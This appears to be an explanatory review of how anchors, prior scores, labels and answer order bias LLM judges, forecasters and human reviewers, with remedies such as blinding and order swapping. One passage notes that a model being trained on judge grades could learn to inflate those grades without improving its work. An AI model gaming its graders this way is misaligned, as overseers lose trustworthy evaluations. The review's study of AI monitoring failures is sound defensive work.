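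The forecasting experiments described here also don't measure how far an irrelevant anchor, such as a random number, moves a predicted probability. Jhang found that random numbers barely affected three commercial models, but the questions were factual and the models could probably answer most of them. Anchors tend to have more influence on uncertain answers, and a model can't recall the outcome of an event that hasn't happened. A model might still ignore a number clearly labelled as random when forecasting, but the factual tests don't show whether it would.

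Another of Jhang's experiments comes closer because it uses a probability scale. It separates three cues that earlier prompts had often mixed: a label marking one option as the status quo, an answer already filled in, and a hint that someone endorses an option. The filled-in answer resembles the default value on a form. Even this isn't a purely irrelevant anchor, since a model could reasonably take it as a recommendation.

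Forecasters are more likely to come across bad numbers that look informative. For a question about the price of Bitcoin on 4 July 2025, Prophet Arena's search agent returned pages from automated prediction sites, with figures from about $83,000 to $131,000. Yang and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without these sources, both for this question and for a similar one five days later. They report that sources made the forecasts worse on one date and better on the other, but two passages of their paper are inconsistent about which date was worse. Two questions are also too few to show whether the bad figures pulled the forecasts toward them.

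## What does this mean for AI systems that check other AI systems?

Developers often have a second model check the first one's work, because any single reviewer misses some faults. The second check adds less when both reviewers miss the same faults.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of bad outputs, and an output gets through only if both pass it. If their mistakes are independent, they jointly miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's "pass" and then misses half of the bad outputs that the first missed, they jointly miss 10%, so out of 1,000 bad outputs, 100 get through instead of 40.

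Testing each reviewer separately may not reveal the problem. Suppose the first reviewer catches 800 of 1,000 bad outputs. If seeing "fail" makes the second reviewer stricter, it might miss only 100 of those 800. If it also misses 100 of the 200 that got past the first reviewer, its overall miss rate is still 20%. But it catches only 100 of those 200, while an independent reviewer with the same miss rate would catch about 160.

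These figures are invented, but the effect is real. In the compliance test, GPT-4.1 made about half as many corrections when it was shown an earlier wrong label. Even reviewers who never see each other's verdicts are unlikely to reach 4%, because they tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

### Averaging removes only random error

Many evaluators call a judge several times and average the grades. This works if the errors differ from call to call, but an anchor in the prompt affects every call. If the anchor shifts every grade by the same amount, then:

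average squared error = shift² + random variance / number of calls

More calls shrink the second term and leave the first as it was.

Suppose a text deserves 4.2, the pass mark is 4.0, and individual grades vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. One grade would pass the text about two thirds of the time. If a prior score in the prompt lowers every grade by 0.4, about the average drop for GPT-4.1, one grade would pass it only about a third of the time. Averaging 100 of these grades would make the mistake more likely, because the average would almost always be close to 3.8 and the text would fail nearly every time. Repeated averages would also agree closely, which would make the wrong result look reliable.

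With enough calls to remove the random error, the same shift changes the decision only for texts whose true grade is between 4.0 and 4.4. If true grades were spread evenly from 3 to 5, that would be 20% of texts. A shift of 0.03, like Llama-3.3-70B's, would change the decision for only 1.5%. Grades for borderline texts may also shift more, since anchors and earlier verdicts tend to have larger effects on uncertain judgments.

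### Panels that make the same mistakes

A panel of different models should do better than repeated calls to one model, because some of each model's errors are its own. Researchers measure how much better with the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 count as 2.2 judges with uncorrelated errors. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that number above about 2.6.

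Those figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulation in which the judges' errors were independent predicted about 94% for the majority vote. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number of votes was also about 2 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be better.

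More accurate judges can have more closely correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, only slightly better than a single judge.

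A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product labels. Its 21 judge configurations had an effective number of only 2.6, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. A low effective number is still a reason to be less confident in a unanimous vote.

Neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues put an anchor in the prompts, so the correlations they measured have other causes, perhaps including similar training data. We can fairly safely infer that showing every judge the same prior score would make their errors more alike. Judges that all favour the first answer would also share errors if they saw the answers in the same order.

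AI reviewers can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), AI reviewers' scores for scientific papers correlated at 0.49 with each other and 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Human reviewers often disagree among themselves, which limits how high the correlation with their scores could be.

### Choosing between two models

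Always showing two models' answers to the judge in the same order can produce a false winner. Suppose the models are equally good, but the judge picks the first answer 55% of the time and the evaluator always lists model A first. Model A will win about 55% of comparisons. That could easily be luck over 100 comparisons, but over 10,000 it would be ten standard errors from an even split, and the evaluator would confidently conclude that model A is better. The experiment in which changing the order made Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT shows that this can happen with real models.

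Correlated errors can also make a real difference look more certain than it is. With ten judges and 100 pairs of answers, an evaluator has 1,000 votes, but the ten votes on each pair are not independent. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treats every vote as separate evidence with one that counts each pair once. On questions about whether an answer stays on topic, the first test found a significant difference in 79% of simulated evaluations, and the second in 52%. On mathematics, the two tests almost always agreed. One set of answers was better according to the benchmark, so the first test overstated the certainty of the result but was not wrong about which set was better.

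### Revision loops

Kapetanovic and colleagues observed lower grades after a failing score in single evaluations, not in a full revision loop. Any claim about what happens over several rounds is therefore an inference, and it depends on why the grade drops.

Suppose a rewritten draft deserves 4.2, the pass mark is 4.0, and the prior score was 3.0. A judge that anchors by moving a quarter of the way to the prior score gives the draft 3.9, and it fails. If the writer resubmits a draft of the same quality, the prior score is now 3.9, so the judge gives it about 4.1 and it passes, one round later than it should have. A judge that takes off 0.4 after any failure gives the draft 3.8 every time, so it never passes. With that judge, a system that limits attempts would discard a good draft, and a system without a limit would keep rewriting it, perhaps making it worse.

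### Grades as training rewards

Developers also use judges' grades to train other models. In one common method, the model in training writes several answers to a prompt, a judge grades them, and training makes the answers with above-average grades more likely. An anchor that lowered every grade by 0.4 would do no harm here, because each grade would stay the same distance from the average.

A uniform shift in grades matters if the reward depends on reaching a threshold. Suppose two answers deserve 4.3 and 3.7, and only grades of 4.0 or more earn a reward. Normally, only the first answer earns it. If an anchor lowers both grades by 0.4, neither does, and the model can't learn which answer was better. A shift that affects some answers more than others is worse, because the worse answer can then earn the reward.

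Some developers keep a training example only if enough judges agree on it. This filter removes many of the mistakes on which judges differ, but keeps the ones they share. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists position bias and a preference for the judge's own outputs among the weaknesses of training on AI feedback. The claim that anchored grades produce worse models is still an inference from how the training works.

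The writer of a text may also supply the anchor, since an AI judge reads the text before grading it. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that authors can raise AI reviewers' scores without improving the science. When a judge's grades are used as training rewards, the writer is the model being trained, and training reinforces whatever raises its grades. A panel offers limited protection because all the judges read the same text.

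### When an earlier verdict helps

Many of the shifts measured so far are too small to change most decisions. Examples include the effect of random numbers on the commercial models in Jhang's tests, the strongest judges' position bias on ordinary pairs, and the effect of prior scores on grades for code reviews.

Seeing an earlier score can also make a judge's grade more accurate. If two independent grades are equally accurate, their average has half the error variance of either. A judge that moves halfway toward a genuine earlier score can get the same benefit. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that seeing earlier scores can help human raters calibrate theirs when individual ratings are noisy. This helps if the goal is the most accurate final grade rather than a check on the first one. In a revision loop, the earlier score is also weaker evidence, because it was given to a draft the writer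 has since changed.

### Why a good explanation proves little

Judges often return a short explanation with the grade, and a developer might read it to check whether the judge relied on an anchor. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested what happens to verdicts and explanations when the evidence stays the same and only a label changes.

Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main tests, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither should have been clearly better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. In one condition, the summaries had no labels. In another, the prompt said that a language model had written one summary and a traditional summarising program had written the other. In a third, the summaries had placebo labels that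 looked credible but carried no information.

The table shows how often each judge chose the summary that carried the "language model" label in the second condition. The last two columns are for a stricter procedure called Proof-Before-Preference.

| Judge | Direct verdict, no labels | Direct verdict, labels | Direct verdict, placebo labels | Stricter procedure, no labels | Stricter procedure, labels |
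|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 96% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 68% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 23% | 6% | 7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 92% | 5% | 5% |

When giving a direct verdict, three of the five judges always chose the summary labelled as a language model's work. Placebo labels also had large effects, though they pushed Qwen2.5-7B toward the other summary.

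The explanations changed too, even when the verdict didn't. Tapwal and colleagues measured whether each explanation's wording was closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other label. The wording matched the favoured label in about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations, 25% to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's and at most 10% of the other models'. But the measure doesn't subtract the rate for explanations written without labels, so it is unclear how many of these matches the labels caused.

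The prompt for direct verdicts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the judge wrote its explanation with both the label and the verdict already in its context window. It could point to real strengths in the chosen summary, but it could have done the same for the other one, since any decent summary has some. An explanation can therefore describe the text accurately and still give the wrong reason for the verdict.

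The labels had a larger effect when the prompt asked the judges for reasons first. They moved the judges' choices by 55 to 71 percentage points when the prompt told the judges to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, compared with 29 to 49 when it asked only for a verdict. The judges had called most unlabelled pairs ties, but with labels they mostly chose the summary labelled as a language model's.

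Proof-Before-Preference separates the evidence from the verdict more strictly:

1. The judge writes notes on each of the four criteria, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
2. The system locks the notes. The judge then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the notes.
3. The system combines the scores into a ranking, and the judge's justification may refer only to the locked notes.

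With this procedure, labels changed the share of choices for the favoured summary by at most one percentage point. But the judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties, with or without labels. A tie was usually the right answer here, and a judge that called every pair a tie would have seemed just as resistant to the labels. The labels also remained in the prompt while the judge wrote its notes, so they could still have influenced the notes.

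Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and tested only small models on one kind of task. They also swapped the labels in another condition, but they say in one place that the labels had almost no influence and elsewhere that the influence was strong.

### Do people correct the AI's number?

A common safeguard is to have a person review the model's grades or labels. The easiest way to test whether that person anchors on the model's answers is to have some people do the same task without seeing those answers.

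In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran such an experiment with 410 annotators. In its main part, groups of five people assigned themes to 200 excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination. When they worked without help, a majority of each group chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested for the same excerpts. When they could see the suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them.

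This also made GPT-4 look better. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with labels from people working alone, and 0.79 when compared with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An F1 score of 1 means the labels match exactly. The task is subjective and has no definitive answers, so some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had missed. But anyone who used the second set of labels as an independent test of GPT-4 would have overestimated how well it agrees with people.

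The errors are easier to see when the correct grade is known. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work had five answers, each already marked right or wrong. Some teachers saw a version with four right answers, for which the fair grade was 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, for which it was 2. The researchers also varied whether the 5 was attributed to a colleague or an AI system.

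When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labeled as AI's. These raw averages differ by 14%, but Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger error with the AI label, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. When the suggested grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

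The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it compares trust in two sources and does not measure anchoring. But the teachers could have worked out the fair grade from the marked answers. If all their errors were toward the suggested 5, their grades ended up about halfway between the fair grade and the 5, even when they thought a colleague had suggested it. Replacing an AI reviewer with a human one therefore doesn't remove the problem.

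People catch many errors, especially obvious ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped or invented digits, about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, and 31% of those that broke the rules for what to count. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, as in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment. It also didn't matter whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, which is evidence against a lasting first impression. This experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions.

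Telling reviewers about a system's mistakes may make them more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who had received such information said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. These figures are self-reported, and noticing some errors is easier than correcting all of them.

Accepting an AI's answer isn't always anchoring. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, points out that people may defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to. Collins also notes that studies usually measure how often people disagree with the AI, which can't distinguish deferring from adjusting too little. Deferring is sensible when the AI is usually right. Michigan Engineering describes a trial with 354 students in which teaching assistants edited AI-suggested feedback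 on essays. Students who received this feedback wrote better revisions than students who received feedback written by humans alone. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgments, though that figure doesn't show what they would have decided without seeing those judgments.

*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a registered trial with schoolteachers, compares teachers who see a suggested grade with teachers who see no AI input, a comparison the Greek experiment lacked. None of these experiments tests people who review an AI's forecasts. That task may be harder, because a teacher can count the correct answers, but someone reviewing a forecast of 0.7 can't check it against the outcome until the question is resolved.

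## Do warnings, reasoning and other prompt changes help?

The easiest remedies leave the anchor in the prompt and change the instructions around it. They are also an option when the anchor can't be removed because the task requires the material that contains it.

### Telling a judge to disregard an earlier score

A warning should work if the model can answer as though the anchor were absent. Step-by-step reasoning should work by adding evidence from the text to the context window before the judge gives a grade.

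Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning and a step-by-step prompt on GPT-4.1, using a single summary. In the warning, they told the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. In the step-by-step prompt, they told it to assess each rubric criterion separately, with evidence, and to base its score only on that analysis. For each version of the prompt, they made 100 calls without a prior score and 100 with each of four prior scores.

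| Prompt | Grade without prior score | Grade with prior score | Change | Slope | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 | – |
| Step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 | 18% |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 | 6% |

Neither prompt reduced the total shift. The gap between −0.43 and −0.46 could be noise, but the step-by-step result is clearly worse. Its slope means that a prior score of 1.0 instead of 3.9 lowered the grade by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the plain prompt. The judge writes its analysis with the prior score in context, so the analysis may just supply reasons for a lower grade. Tapwal and colleagues similarly found that labels had a larger effect on judges that gave reasons first.

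The warning removed the influence of the prior score's value, but it also raised the judge's grades whether or not the prompt contained a score. The gap between grades with and without a prior score was as large as before. With a prior score, the average grade rose from 3.82 to 4.04, just over the pass mark, so a developer who looked only at those grades might wrongly conclude that the warning had fixed about half the problem.

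### The same prompts on compliance messages

The warning worked better on the 441 compliance messages. The table shows how many of them GPT-4.1 classified correctly, with and without a wrong label in the prompt. The first two columns of figures cover the 219 messages that the original classifier had classified correctly, and the last two cover the 222 it had misclassified.

| Prompt | Classifier right, no label | Classifier right, wrong label | Classifier wrong, no label | Classifier wrong, wrong label |
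|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 167 | 150 | 48 | 25 |
| Step by step | 149 | 137 | 82 | 50 |
| Warning | 163 | 163 | 66 | 50 |

On the 219 messages, a planted wrong label lowered accuracy by 7.8 percentage points with the plain prompt and did not change it with the prompt that included a warning. The 95% interval for the warned prompt runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6, so a moderate loss is still possible. The 7.8-point difference between the two prompts is unlikely to be due to chance (the interval is 1.8 to 13.7). With step-by-step reasoning, the wrong label lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, which is not clearly different from the loss with the plain prompt.

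The label still influenced GPT-4.1 under the warning, even though the net loss was zero. GPT-4.1 switched from the correct answer to the planted label on seven messages, and at least seven others must have changed from wrong to right to keep the total at 163. On the other 222 messages, the wrong label cut the warned prompt's corrections from 66 to 50. Those labels were a real classifier's mistakes, and GPT-4.1 often made the same mistakes by itself, so they may have been harder to disregard than labels planted at random.

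The summary trial made hundreds of calls about one text, so it measures the shift on that text precisely but not how common such shifts are. It also can't show whether the warning made the judge more accurate, because the summary had no established correct grade. The compliance trial used hundreds of different messages with human labels, so it can measure accuracy and suggest what would happen with similar messages, though less precisely and only for one model in one company's system.

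The anchors also worked differently. A planted label pulls the judge toward one particular wrong answer, and describing a message as a revision hardly changed how many errors GPT-4.1 corrected. In the summary trial, however, part of the drop seems to come from any sign of an earlier failure. The warning may stop GPT-4.1 from following an anchor's value but not prevent this general drop, which would fit both results. Repeating the summary trial on many texts with known grades would test this explanation.

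Vaguer warnings have had mixed results. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite a study by Sumita and colleagues in which making models aware of cognitive biases through prompts reduced those biases. But when Bose told gpt-oss-120B it was in a study of anchoring, its estimates of invented quantities were still almost identical to the anchors. This was a weak warning, since the prompt named the bias without asking the model to avoid it.

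### Telling a current model to set aside what it knows

Telling a model to ignore something can change its answer without reducing the error. Jhang tested this on current models using known outcomes instead of numeric anchors. The models first estimated how likely an outcome was in each of 90 everyday situations. In separate conversations, they were told the outcome and asked to reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone, with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside.

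The instruction lowered the reconstructed probabilities by 3.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort. People typically overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, an error that lower numbers would reduce. But with the instruction, both models erred in the opposite direction, giving reconstructed predictions below their original ones. Gemini's were also too low without it, so the instruction moved them further from the originals. Jhang doesn't identify the cause.

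### Ignoring an expert, or hearing from two

Simple prompts also failed when the anchor was another person's forecast. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) used questions from an online prediction game. One asked for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 p.m. on Sunday and gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F. The prompt then added a prediction from the game's "expert", 60°F in one version and 76°F in the other.

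They tested four remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 12 questions of this kind, asking each version 30 times. They had the models reason step by step, ignore the prediction, state general principles before answering, or reflect on an answer and correct it. The published gaps between answers give these average anchoring indexes.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
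| Principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the remedies made a worthwhile difference. When GPT-4o was told to ignore the prediction, its average answers to the Ottawa question were still 15.6°F apart, nearly as far apart as the predictions themselves, which differed by 16°F. Following an expert's forecast can be reasonable, but not when the model has been told to ignore it. The instruction may have been weakened because the same sentence described the prediction as an expert's answer. Both models are old, and Lou and Sun's tests don't show whether newer ones would follow the instruction.

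Showing both predictions at once worked better. The idea comes from advice for people, who are less likely to fix on one figure if they gather information from several angles. On eight of the 12 questions, the two predictions were on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and showing it both brought its answer back close to that original one. For the Ottawa temperature, it answered 68.5°F with both predictions and 68.0°F with neither.

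On the other four questions, both predictions were on the same side, and the shift remained. In one case, GPT-4 answered 6 without the predictions and 10 with both. Two anchors can cancel out only if they pull in opposite directions. Someone with only one suspect figure would have to make up a second, and would need a rough idea of the right answer to put it on the other side.

Lou and Sun also judged success by whether GPT-4 returned to its earlier answer, not whether that answer was right. For the Ottawa question, the earlier answer was just the previous Sunday's temperature, another number in the prompt.

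### Rethinking, background knowledge and independent criteria

Huang and colleagues tried four prompt changes on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the SynAnchors questions:

- Caution. The prompt told the model to interpret the question carefully and think cautiously.
- Background knowledge. The prompt added a relevant fact that didn't give away the answer. For a question about how much plastic packaging UK homes throw out, it gave the number of households.
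- Rethinking. After the model answered, another turn asked it to rethink and give a more accurate answer.
- Independent criteria. The model first had to work out how it would assess the quantity if nobody had supplied a reference value, using up to 128 tokens. It then gave a final answer based on those thoughts. Huang and colleagues call this two-stage method Anti-DP, after the dual-process theory that slow, deliberate thinking can correct fast intuitions.

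The table shows the percentage of questions that met their definition of anchoring.

| Prompt | Llama, comparison | Llama, slot machine | Qwen, comparison | Qwen, slot machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 38.3% | 29.0% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Caution | 38.3% | 34.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Background knowledge | 43.3% | 62.2% | 38.3% | 42.5% |
| Rethinking | 36.7% | 41.0% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| Independent criteria | 19.0% | 33.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |

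Independent criteria helped most on comparison questions, halving the share for Llama. Rethinking also gave the model another turn but made Qwen worse, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the improvement. The two-stage prompt combined reasoning with a warning not to accept the reference value uncritically, and the experiment doesn't show which part helped.

All four prompts raised the share of slot-machine questions that counted as anchored, for both models. Some of this increase may come from the measure, which counts changes in any direction. Background knowledge can lead the model to calculate an answer, for example by multiplying the number of households by a guess at the waste from each one, and different guesses give very different totals. The slot-machine results don't prove that these prompts strengthened the effect of the random number, but they also show no sign that the prompts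 protected against it.

Background knowledge should reduce anchoring if it makes the model more certain of its answer, but a fact such as the number of households can leave most of the uncertainty in place. If resistance to anchoring depends on certainty and not on accuracy, as Owusu and colleagues note, adding a false fact that the model firmly believed would also reduce anchoring, but the answer would be wrong.

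Changing the form of the answer has had mixed results too. In Jhang's main experiment, asking for five estimates instead of one did not consistently change the influence of random numbers. The anchoring index fell sharply for Qwen3-8B and rose for gpt-oss-120b, though both changes could be noise. In a later pilot with GPT-4o-mini, which used only four questions per condition, Jhang asked for five estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The gap between answers after high and low irrelevant anchors fell from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. In a larger follow-up, smaller scales made models less likely to repeat percentages from the prompt but also made their probabilities less accurate.

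### Models trained to reason

Prompting an ordinary model to reason is different from using a model trained to reason. In October 2026, Kraishan compared models with and without reasoning. He tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off. For the DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, he compared a reasoning model with a similar model without reasoning.

Across all six biases in the study, the reasoning models were no less biased. Their average bias was 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (interval −0.01 to 0.07). On anchoring alone, the Qwen3 reasoning model scored lowest (0.11) and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning scored highest (0.20), but this part of the study had only five scenarios.

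Kraishan also raised the limit on reasoning from 1,024 tokens to 8,192, but this was a poor way to make the models reason for longer. Claude's average rose from 437 tokens to 620, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting, and the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models often exceeded the lowest limit. So Kraishan compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used, and found no reliable decline in bias as token use rose. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.1 reasoned at length, so the results provide little evidence about how doing so would affect their bias.

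For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a newer model, more reasoning effort reduced the influence of Jhang's supposedly reliable source but not that of random numbers, which had almost no influence to begin with. Reasoning models may therefore help most when a wrong figure looks credible, but this result comes from one model.

In Kraishan's study, anchoring fell slightly when an added line instructed the models to repeat every number in the prompt, including the anchor, before answering. The average anchoring score fell in all five scenarios, by a mean of 0.015 from a typical score of about 0.16 (roughly a tenth), though it rose for DeepSeek-V3. With only five scenarios, the overall reduction could be chance (p = 0.057).

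This result could be right even though it seems to conflict with one from Huang and colleagues, which could also be right. They found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often in its reasoning on questions where it wasn't anchored. But a model may mention a number because it is already using it, whereas a model forced to begin every answer with the number mentions it whether or not it is using it.

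### Telling a search agent to look for opposing evidence

A model that can search can look for evidence against an anchor as well as reconsider it. Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. The first was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis", and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen.

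The table shows the changes in percentage points compared with no added instruction. "Opened" is the share of questions on which the model opened a document that supported the right answer.

| Model | Seek opposing evidence: opened | Seek opposing evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
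| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The user's suggestion lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, and the instruction to seek opposing evidence recovered nearly all of that loss. The instruction to read both sides was less effective for both GPT models, probably because it covers only candidates the model has already seen. Their searches often found none of the other candidate's documents.

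The instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, even though GLM-5 opened hardly any more opposing evidence. It had usually opened such documents without the instruction. The gain was larger than the 21 points GLM-5 had lost to the suggestion, so the instruction may have improved its handling of conflicting evidence in general. Xiao and Yu didn't report the instruction's effect without a suggestion, which would show whether it did.

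MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence and became less accurate. One possible reason is that when the model already leans toward the right answer, "evidence against your current leading hypothesis" means evidence for the wrong one. But the instruction to read both sides doesn't have this problem, and it lowered accuracy at least as much. Without either instruction, MiniMax still gave the suggested wrong answer in 45% of the cases where it had opened a document supporting the right one, so its main difficulty was weighing the evidence after finding it.

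## Do hiding the anchor, swapping the order, statistical correction and retraining work?

Prompt changes try to weaken the anchor's influence but leave it in the context window. If two prompts differ only in the prior score, deleting the line with that score makes them identical. Any judge model must then give both the same distribution of grades, so the anchoring index is zero by construction.

To remove the anchor, a judge grades each item in a fresh context, without the attempt number, prior score or revision note, and a forecaster makes its forecast before seeing the market price.

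The guarantee covers only the text that the software removes. An opening such as "In this revised version" may still identify an answer as a rewrite, and a forecaster with a search tool may find the market price by itself, which is why Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market sites. Removing text also doesn't make two reviewers' errors independent, because both may get the same difficult cases wrong.

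### Ignoring information and not having it

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) compared telling models to ignore information with removing it from the prompt. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They measured each answer in log-odds, ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no"), and compared it with the same model's answer when the prompt left out race and gender. The table shows the average distance from that blinded answer.

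| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions also partly reduced the differences between groups, so some of the extra distance comes from a general shift, often toward "yes". The last row matters most for system design, because the model had a clean copy of the case and was told to consider nothing else, but the original was still in its context window. Designers therefore have to remove the information before the model reads the material.

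Christian and Mazor then gave each model the answer from a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the redacted case. The models' final answers were closer to these blinded answers than they had been with any instruction, and they no longer significantly favoured any group.

Leaving the redaction to the model was less reliable. When the models could call a blinded copy and were told to ignore race and gender, Qwen did so 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. Gendered pronouns remained in 78% of Qwen's calls and 33% of GPT-4.1's. The models also sometimes overruled the copy. In a second experiment, about disputes between the user and another person, GPT-4.1 followed the blinded answer in 83% of cases when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. It is safer to have software do the redaction and to treat the blinded answer as final. Christian and Mazor didn't test prior scores or numeric anchors,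 but removal works the same way for any text.

### What removal costs, and when the information should return

Grading each essay in a fresh context can cost less than grading them one by one in the same conversation. Suppose the grading instructions take 1,000 tokens and each of 20 essays takes 500. Grading all the essays in one prompt uses 11,000 input tokens. Using a fresh context for each essay takes 30,000, because every call repeats the instructions. Sending the essays one by one in the same conversation takes 125,000, not counting the judge's replies, because each call also includes all the earlier essays. Caching can make the repeated text cheaper.

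The larger cost is lost information. A judge that doesn't know about the previous review can't check whether the writer fixed the fault that made the last draft fail, and a forecaster without the price may lack the best evidence available. The information can return once the first judgment is on record:

1. The judge grades the draft in a fresh context, and the software stores the grade.
2. A separate call receives the faults from the earlier review, without its score, and checks whether each one is still there.
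3. The software combines the two results by a fixed rule.

For forecasts, the software can average the stored forecast with the price. This worked well on the MarketLiquid questions and avoids counting the price twice. The other option is to show the model the price after it has given its own number and let it revise, but none of the forecasting studies described earlier tests this.

A random number should never return, and neither should an earlier score if the second grade is meant as an independent check.

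### Swapping two answers

A developer can't remove order from a pairwise comparison, but can show the pair in both orders. Suppose a judge's real preference for answer A over answer B is 0.5 in log-odds (a probability of 0.62), and coming first adds 1 to an answer's log-odds.

| Order | Log-odds for A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| A second | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.38 |

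The two probabilities average 0.60, slightly below the true 0.62. The two log-odds average 0.5, which converts to the true 0.62 because the bonus counts once for A and once against it, and so cancels out. In this model, averaging probabilities always keeps the preferred answer ahead but moves the result toward 0.5. With a bonus of 3 instead of 1, the average probability would be 0.52.

Many systems keep only the verdicts and count a disagreement as a tie. In the example, a judge that always prints its more likely verdict picks A in one order and B in the other, and recording a tie loses the fact that it favoured A more strongly than it favoured B. If the judge instead samples its verdicts according to their probabilities, it contradicts itself on 58% of such pairs, picks A twice on 31% and picks B twice on 11%. Discarding the ties would give A 73% of the remaining pairs, which overstates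 the preference. Counting each tie as half a win gives 0.60 again.

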